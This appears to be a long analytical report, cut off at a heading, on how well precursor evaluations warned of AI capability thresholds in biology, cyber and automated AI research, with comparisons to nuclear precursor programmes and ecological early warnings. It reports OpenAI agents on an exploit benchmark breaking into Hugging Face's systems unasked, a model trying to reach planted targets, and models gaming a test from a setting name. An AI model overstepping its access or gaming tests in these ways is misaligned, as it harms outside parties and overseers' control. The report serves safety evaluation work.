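Developers made most of the decisions to add safeguards because they were unsure whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic added them to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the tests it ran first, which included trials with human participants, expert attempts to misuse the model and long virology tasks. Astra's first restrictions also came before OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical.

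ChatGPT agent's scores would have supported either decision. On virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, and the much older GPT-4o had already beaten the average human score. On laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the median expert. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by doing the work, it scored in the top fifth of PhD-level experts but fell short of the experts' consensus answers.

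OpenAI gave a different reason for its decision. Each recent gain looked minor on its own, but a series of them could carry a model across the threshold without any one release standing out. Seven outside experts had also each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The precursor tasks had prompted the preparations in February, and people made the decision in July based on a broader view of the trend.

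A developer that acts while still uncertain avoids the worst kind of miss, which is having a dangerous model on sale while it waits for proof. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* also argues that starting early let the company test and refine the safeguards before it needed them.

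But whether evaluators "cannot rule out" a danger depends on their evidence as well as on the model. If a test becomes too easy, they become less sure that the next model is safe, even if it is no more dangerous than the last. The phrase also has no fixed threshold, so a company that acts at a 5% chance of danger and one that waits for 30% could both use it honestly.

The doubt can also last more than a year. In September 2026, 14 months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still treated Astra as High in biology only as a precaution. To avoid underestimating the model, it also calculated scores that counted refusals as correct.

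| Biology test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions on the tacit-knowledge test, and its pass depends entirely on how OpenAI counts those refusals. OpenAI writes that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. A company that already treats its models as High and has safeguards in place has little to gain from proving that they are High, so finding out is much less urgent.

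At the next level up, OpenAI made the opposite decision, judging Astra below Critical in biology because it missed the threshold on all four tests of biological design. OpenAI says the thresholds for three of these tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. A test that OpenAI was about to retire had a more obvious problem, since Astra scored 0% on it although the weaker Sol had scored 7.6%. Some unfinished versions of Astra had also inferred from the name of a setting that there was only one right answer.

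These results are some evidence that Astra is below Critical, especially since it scored almost exactly as Sol did on one of the better tests. But the tests' miss rate is unknown, which limits how reassuring the results are.

### Why a declared threshold is not the arrival of the danger

The dates in the table could be too early or too late. ChatGPT agent may never have had the capability that OpenAI's High level describes, in which case July 2025 is too early. Astra could presumably attack a hardened browser before anyone asked it to, so 1 September is probably too late. In cyber, the capability might even have been present before the first alert, which would make the true lead time negative.

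When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical forum discussion, quotes this statement, and a commenter there asks how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that is treated as if it had. The public gets the same safeguards either way, but a back-test depends on whether the model actually reached the threshold.

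OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that its next models would be High, and in July it decided to treat one as High on mixed scores. The prediction therefore came true partly because of OpenAI's own decision. That is no sign of bad faith, but it makes the five months of lead time weaker evidence for the precursor tasks than they seem.

A company can also change what the threshold means. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August 2026, it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, so they might well have crossed the old threshold. The company concludes that they do not meet the new one.

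Anthropic has published no score for this higher threshold, which it calls CB-2. In the exercise with expert teams, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Most participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours available. thezvi thinks Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to have crossed the threshold because he considers the overall improvement modest, but he asks what higher number would have triggered it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden change in advance.

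### Was the biology alarm false?

Hong and colleagues tested the biology warning in a 2026 randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants. They compared novices who could use AI models from mid-2025, the generation of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, with novices who could not. The trial found no significant gain on its main outcome.

This is the best evidence so far that the alarm in 2025 was early, because it comes from people's work in a laboratory rather than from question sets that test a model's knowledge. It also fits the view of OpenAI's outside experts that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. If the models gave novices little help with harmless work, they probably gave them little help with weapons, which are harder to make.

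However, the result is compatible with a real effect. If 10% of people without AI complete a task and a model doubles this to 20%, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would detect the difference only about four times in ten. Doubling the success rate of would-be attackers would matter a great deal. A trial also measures the average participant over a limited time, whereas the expert panel was most worried about a resourceful novice who persists.

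Even with a true null result, the alert would be a false alarm only if the capability was still far away. The trial does not show what the stronger models of 2026 can do, and no similar trial has tested them. The trial's results also came too late to guide the decisions of May and July 2025.

The 2025 models were probably below the threshold as the companies defined it, and the safeguards came somewhat before they were needed. Developers should prefer adding safeguards too early to adding them too late. The early safeguards led to refusals that inconvenienced legitimate biologists, and they required engineering work that the companies expected to need soon anyway.

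### The Hugging Face intrusion as a possible miss

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated no model above High in cybersecurity at that point, and it did not say that a model might be Critical until August.

OpenAI had applied the High rating since February, and High already includes automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The intrusion therefore doesn't count as a miss for the High threshold, and if anything it confirmed that the warning was right.

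It looks more like a miss for Critical. A model can also reach that level if, given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target. The agents' goal was to do well on a test, and they worked out for themselves that attacking another company might help. Whether they had Critical ability then depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target and the method as novel. OpenAI evidently thinks they did not, since it calls Astra the first model to reach the level, but the definition is loose enough that others could disagree.

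The larger failure was that OpenAI and Anthropic recognised the danger in time but then did not apply their safeguards to some users or work that seemed internal. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the intrusion, but the agents were running without them in an internal evaluation. The guidelines in the Deep Research card already called for protection against misaligned behaviour when a High model is in large-scale internal use, but OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every test. Anthropic's contractors had a similar exemption from its biology filters.

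The capability tests also measured only whether models *could* attack a network, not whether they would attack an outside company without being asked. After the intrusion, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, though OpenAI warns that a model with no failures in its alignment tests may still behave unreliably elsewhere. At Sol's rate, even a small test before July would probably have revealed the problem.

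## Whether warnings came in time for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its capability threshold for automated AI research. The danger is that models will speed up the building of better models until safeguards can't keep up. This speedup happens inside the company, so Anthropic could measure it directly as well as through precursor tasks, but it still had trouble telling when the threshold was near.

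### Two routes to the threshold

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways a model can meet the threshold under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The other concerns the company's overall progress. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings the progress that used to take two. It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

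These conditions rule out some false alarms. A company might also progress faster because it hired twice as many researchers or bought far more computing power, which would not show that AI was driving the research. Comparing with the fastest earlier period keeps ordinary progress from looking dramatic after a slow year.

### Pace of progress and productivity

Anthropic's policy distinguishes a doubling of the pace of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity, and the difference can be large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that the pace of progress had only about doubled.

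Both figures could be right, because AI doesn't shorten every part of a research project. Researchers may still have to wait for a training run to finish, for example. If AI makes a share $s$ of the process $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall pace rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

| Share of the process that becomes 12 times faster | Overall pace |
|---|---|
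| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times |

A 12-fold gain would double the overall pace if it applied to about 55% of the process. If AI could help with only half of the process, even an infinitely fast assistant could at most double the pace.

But the 12-fold figure is probably too high. It comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

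Researchers' code output is easier to count but still hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. Under that assumption, all of his economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption is generous because AI-written code may be longer or less useful.

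### From task suites to a staff survey

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a checkpoint for autonomous work well below the threshold. A model would reach it by completing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The checkpoint is a reasonable necessary-component precursor for the first route, because a model that can't finish half a day's programming can't replace a research team. It is much less informative about the second route, since a model that can do only short tasks may still save researchers a lot of time.

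METR's estimates suggest that models passed this checkpoint early enough for it to be a useful warning. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, nine months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. However, METR's tasks differed from Anthropic's, and its estimate was very uncertain.

*wunan's shortform* quotes a thread complaining that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to saturation. Heavy users of the model reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The thread's author suspected these figures were inflated, but saw very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. wunan did not believe the figures at all, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

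Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied on a staff survey. The report argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few participants and answer options, and METR criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

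METR's more basic criticism was that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A researcher who works much faster with a model can still truthfully answer that it couldn't replace a colleague, so the survey was poorly suited to detecting this kind of acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other measures that might give earlier warning.

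By then, Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not cover it, because the review applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. After Mythos Preview's release, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell.

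### An estimate just under two

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and that the company rated the risk from automated research low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that a 2025 speed-up had come mainly from something other than AI, but thought its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's report but had not.

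METR reviewed the section on automated research, with access to the unredacted report, and published its findings on 5 November. According to Zinner, METR used the private report's own figures to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was within 2% of the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

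METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

None of the available methods can distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration of 1.9. If the true baseline was one point lower, at 9, the acceleration is 2.1 and the company is over the threshold of 2, and if the baseline was 12, the acceleration is 1.6.

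### Six days in November

METR's other post of 5 November reported on its 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. thezvi quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

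Much of the public evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic had already used this index in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. If the figure is roughly right, AI's share of the acceleration is easily large enough to count as substantial, which is what Anthropic's policy requires.

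The index may overstate the change, because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also noted that further automation could speed up progress more than its estimate suggests. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and was not confident in this conclusion.

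On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. thezvi quotes the card's estimate of the acceleration, 1.88, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave a factor of 2 or more.

The published estimates were all close together:

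| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) |

These figures come from different data and methods, so they don't show a steady rise towards 2 and can't be used to date any crossing of 2. For example, METR's estimate was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

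The next day, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In the amendment, the company stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This determination did not rest on observations of current models, so it did not formally contradict the system card.

Anthropic had changed the relevant paragraph twice. In the original filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it kept the admission but removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

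### Whether Anthropic had already crossed it

Cotra, the METR researcher, read METR's November assessment and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. thezvi agrees, and argues that Anthropic had to treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached it. He thinks the company could not confidently place itself below the threshold, because the estimate was 1.88 and nearly a third of the fits were at 2 or above.

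His argument is strong by Anthropic's own earlier standard. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold. The share of fits above 2 is not exactly the probability that Anthropic had crossed the research threshold, but the figures don't rule it out. If Anthropic requires a best estimate above 2 before it acts, it gives up most of the caution it showed in biology.

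thezvi also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay under the threshold. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. That is thin evidence of a motive, since developers may change a model before release for many other reasons. A weaker public model also wouldn't slow down Anthropic's researchers, who already had a newer internal one. Because the second route measures the progress of the whole company, a judgement about one released model can't show whether the company has met it.

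Anthropic deserves credit for including expected acceleration in its policy and acting on it, because a company that waits for a confirmed doubling is too late to prepare for it. Anthropic also gave METR access to unreleased benchmark scores, training data and staff, and allowed it to publish conclusions unflattering to the August report.

But outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the declaration. According to Zinner, the prospectus doesn't name the future models or give the size and timing of the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

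Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker one to withhold the expected size and date of the acceleration, which Anthropic could publish without revealing how it plans to achieve it.

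Where Anthropic made the announcement may also have affected its wording. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the same amendment set a price range for a share sale of up to $64.4 billion. A company selling shares can face lawsuits over risks it fails to disclose, so it has more reason to mention even a possible crossing in a share-sale filing than in a system card. This may help explain why Anthropic was more cautious in the amendment than in the system card, though it doesn't make the determination wrong.

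### Whether the warning left time to act

The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the declaration came late or early. It came almost four months late if Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, as METR thought plausible, but early, by an unknown amount, if the doubling depends on models still in development.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity once it meets the threshold, and to use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and models. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, using adversarial tests and studies of their internal workings. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. McCandlish had promised a report in the coming weeks on the company's pace and its position under the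 policy, along with new safety and security measures.

Anthropic had put most of its biology safeguards in place when it released Claude Opus 4, but it declared the threshold for automated research met while it was still working out the response. The consequences may not be immediate, since Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* notes that there is no evidence that Anthropic has built a system that can improve itself without human help. But faster research leaves less time to finish the safeguards, so a delay matters more here than at a threshold that doesn't affect the pace of progress.

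### Why measures of pace come late

A change of pace takes time to show in benchmark scores. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and individual models score up to three points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, a model finished three months later will be about three points above the old trend, which is still within the normal range. After six months, the gap will be six points, but a one-time jump could produce the same gap. An observer could tell the two apart nine months after the change, when the gap will have grown to nine points if the pace doubled but stayed at six if there was only a jump.

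Anthropic first reported a one-time jump in capabilities on its own index, and concluded only later, in the Mythos 5.2 card, that a lasting change in slope fit the scores better. Even a perfect index would also reflect research done months earlier, because the work that improves a model happens before the model has any scores.

Outsiders see the change even later. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain the scores by a single jump at Mythos Preview. The faster trend became visible with the unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

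Measures inside the company can give earlier notice, but they are less reliable. Staff know at once if a model saves them time, but they are bad at estimating how much. A randomised comparison would be better because it wouldn't depend on their impressions. Anthropic could randomly assign similar research tasks to be done with or without the newest model and measure how long they take. This would take up researchers' time, and it would still measure productivity instead of pace.

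Anthropic could also set an alert threshold below 2. Based on METR's calculation, an alert at 1.5 would have gone off no later than the private August report, nearly three months before the declaration. That would have left enough time to start on the planned monitoring, at the risk of a false alarm if the acceleration stopped short of 2.

### What the precursor tasks contributed

The early tasks gave warning in time for automated AI research. Models could do hours of programming well before anyone thought they might replace a research team, and success on these tasks was a good reason to look more closely. According to thezvi, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of the research tasks in an internal benchmark, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR still thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate Anthropic's AI research, so even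 month-long tasks provide some warning before models can replace the research staff.

The tasks were much less useful for the second route, because they measured what a model could do alone. METR learned that Anthropic's research was speeding up mainly because people used AI as an assistant, and only slightly because AI completed projects without them. A developer waiting for models to pass a test of independent research could have missed a doubling in the pace of research.

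Specialists also struggled to use models' capabilities to predict the acceleration. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A model's ability to finish a 12-hour task doesn't show how much of a company's research consists of such tasks, or how long people need to check the results.

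OpenAI's figures on how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help are a better guide than a test suite to whether agents could replace researchers. Like a test suite, though, they leave out the benefit of agents that need some help.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework named a leading and a lagging indicator for its Critical level in AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is a research agent that outperforms human scientists. The lagging indicator is progress fast enough to achieve a new model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling, and OpenAI could confirm it only after months of extremely fast progress.

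Google DeepMind has the option of basing an alert on how much models speed up its own research. This avoids relying on saturated tests and can capture the effect of AI assistants. Google DeepMind would still need a baseline from before AI contributed much to its research, and it should record one now, because the comparison gets harder as more of the work depends on AI.

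## Precursor programmes in nuclear safety and complex-systems science

Nuclear regulators were studying precursors decades before AI developers did, and ecologists study similar warning signs. In nuclear engineering, a precursor is something that went wrong at a real plant and would have damaged the reactor core if a few other things had gone wrong too. Ecologists look for changes in how a lake or an animal population fluctuates before it collapses. Neither group sets tests the way AI evaluators do, but both have had time to find out where their warnings fail.

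### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

In 1978, a review group recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse precursors as they appeared. Part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, not from each one separately.

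The method needs a model of how accidents happen. An event tree begins with a disturbance, such as the loss of a plant's outside power supply, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and some end in core damage. To score a real event, an analyst changes the model to match what happened. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, and equipment that worked or was never needed generally keeps its usual probability.

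Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other generator fails 2% of the time, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in 5% of those cases (both figures are invented), the conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. The event receives this score even though the second generator started and nobody was harmed, because the score measures how likely the initial failures were to lead to core damage.

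The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) uses this conditional probability when a disturbance has occurred. If inspectors find a fault before any disturbance, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it existed:

$$\Delta\text{CDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{fault present}) - P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{normal plant})$$

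Both probabilities cover the same period. An event is a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For disturbances, the cut-off for a precursor can be higher than 1 in a million. At the Waterford plant in 2024, a transformer fire shut down the reactor and scored 6 in a million. It was not a precursor because the cut-off at that plant was 18 in a million, which is what a more routine loss of cooling equipment there would have scored.

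Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports from plants in 2024. Screening removed 141 of them before the detailed analysis, and nine of the remaining 24 described precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor, for which the plant had not filed a report.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In February 2002, an inspection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found cracks in three of the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. During repairs, one came loose. Water containing boric acid had leaked out and eaten a cavity in the vessel's steel lid. At the thinnest point, only the stainless steel lining remained, about 9.5 millimetres thick. The NRC notes that the lining was not designed to bear the load. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

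A plant should be able to withstand such a leak, since emergency pumps replace the lost water and later recirculate the water that collects in a sump. But debris could have clogged the sump at Davis-Besse, and the high-pressure pumps had a design fault that could have damaged them during recirculation. NRC analysts therefore raised the frequency of leaks, the chance of a blocked sump and the chance of pump failure in their model of the plant. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the increase in the probability of core damage at 0.006, or about 1 in 170.

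A simplified calculation with invented inputs shows why the combination mattered. If the lid had a 3% chance of bursting within the year, and emergency cooling would then have failed 20% of the time, the probability of core damage was 0.6%. Had the emergency cooling been in good order and failed only 0.1% of the time, the probability with the same damaged lid would have been 0.003%, still high enough to count as a precursor but far too low to count as a significant one.

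The programme scored this event but did not predict it. According to the NRC, the plant's operator concluded that the corrosion had begun as early as 1996. In 1999, staff had to clean boric acid and corrosion deposits off the air coolers nine times, after several years without any cleaning. They blamed corrosion in the coolers themselves. The US Government Accountability Office's review, GAO (2004), includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector saw in 2000. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the operator's admission that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

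These signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a review for the US Department of Energy, contrasts them with the damaged seals and falling foam that preceded the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. In the shuttle cases, the component that eventually caused the disaster had already been failing visibly. At Davis-Besse, someone would have had to connect dirty air coolers with a hole in a different part of the plant.

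### Whether the scores predict accidents

If the scores are accurate, adding them up should give roughly the number of core-damage accidents to expect. The NRC's list of significant precursors makes a rough check possible:

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | 26 | 0.88 |
| 1980s | 12 | 0.04 |
| 1990s | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2000 to mid-2024 | 1 | 0.006 |

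The scores in the first row imply about one accident, which matches the one that occurred, at Three Mile Island. The list leaves that accident out because the core was actually damaged. The other rows add up to 0.06, and no US power reactor has had such an accident since. This is encouraging but proves little. Two events, a fire at Browns Ferry and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco, supply 0.7 of the 0.88. And even if every score since 1980 were ten times too low, there would have been a 54% chance of seeing no accident.

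The events before Three Mile Island also show the limits of ranking precursors by score. A stuck relief valve was central to that accident, and eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design. The NRC's precursor programme did not exist until after the accident, but the Davis-Besse event is now on its list with a score of 1 in 1,000, the lowest that still counts as significant. Later in 1977, a test at the same plant showed that two emergency pumps were out of order, an event with a score 30 times higher. A regulator who had looked only at the highest scores would have paid less attention to the event that most resembled the accident.

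The accident models are also incomplete. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) reports that about 26% of the precursors between 1993 and 2004 began or developed in a way that the plant's risk assessment did not explicitly include, even though engineers had studied these plants for decades and had complete drawings of them. Half of the faults found between 1997 and 2004 had gone unnoticed since before 1997, and a few had been there since the plant was built.

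The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of the total risk. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history, compared with 149 and 138 in earlier reports. But two of the 74 account for about 65% of the decade's precursor risk, and the total risk shows no significant trend over those ten years.

The programme is more convincing as a way of learning from failures than as a forecast. It finds combinations of faults missing from the models and gives plant operators a reason to fix them. If they do, the accident becomes less likely, which also makes the scores harder to verify.

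### Minor events in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have long argued about whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that reducing the minor accidents would prevent the major ones. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, although the refinery's rate of ordinary injuries had looked good. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so the injury rate was poor evidence about the risk of an explosion.

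In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts safety indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 is the most *lagging*, because it records harm that has already happened, and Tier 4 is the most *leading*. The last column of the table lists possible counterparts for an AI developer.

| Tier | In a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of dangerous material with serious consequences | A model causes serious harm outside the company |
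| 2 | A smaller release | An agent enters an outside system but does little damage |
| 3 | A demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve opening | A monitor stops an agent that is trying to leave its test environment |
| 4 | Poor operating discipline, such as overdue inspections | Staff run tests without the required monitoring |

The evidence that minor events predict major ones is mixed. Yorio and Moore (2018), who studied more than 25,000 US mining sites, found that less severe injuries at a site were associated with a higher chance of a later death there. At US reactors between 1993 and 2004, however, the rate of the least serious class of precursors rose while the rate of the second most serious class fell. Part of that rise came from wider screening, which added 20 events, and the blackout of August 2003, which added three. Minor events seem most useful as warnings when they share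 a cause with the major accident. A count of all minor events can rise or fall for many other reasons.

For AI, this is a reason to track Tier 3 events rather than count bad behaviour in general. An agent that tries to get around a network restriction is using some of the skills that a serious attack would need. Giving a rude answer doesn't use those skills, so fewer rude answers would be no more reassuring than Texas City's injury rate.

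### Why systems slow down near a tipping point

Ecologists often have no model of how a sudden change would happen. A shallow lake may stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then suddenly turn murky and stay murky even if the pollution falls somewhat. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviewed signs that might precede such changes in systems as different as lakes, the climate and financial markets.

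Their main candidate is *critical slowing down*. A stable system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance, such as a storm that stirs up mud. Close to certain kinds of tipping point, the forces that bring it back become weak, so it returns more slowly. The simplest description is

$$x_{n+1} = \alpha x_n + \sigma \varepsilon_n$$

Here $x_n$ is the distance from the normal state at measurement $n$, $\varepsilon_n$ is a random disturbance with a variance of 1, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the disturbances. The number $\alpha$ is the share of a deviation that remains by the next measurement. It is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. In the long run, the variance of the system is

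$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

As the system approaches the tipping point, $\alpha$ approaches 1. Autocorrelation and variance both rise, even if the disturbances stay the same size:

| Autocorrelation $\alpha$ | Measurements until half a deviation has gone | Variance, in units of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer can therefore look for a warning in ordinary fluctuations without knowing the mechanism in detail, but doing so takes a lot of data. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, successive measurements are so similar that 100 of them give an estimate of the average about as precise as five independent ones would.

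Experiments have confirmed the effect. Drake and Griffen (2010) gradually reduced the food of laboratory populations of water fleas and compared them with populations kept in constant conditions. Warning signs appeared as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the populations became unable to sustain themselves. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested the effect in a whole lake. Over three years they added predatory fish, which reorganised the food web, and they monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the reorganisation was complete.

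In both experiments, the researchers knew what they were changing and in which direction. They also had something to compare the results with, which people watching a single lake or climate usually lack.

### Collapse without warning, and warning without collapse

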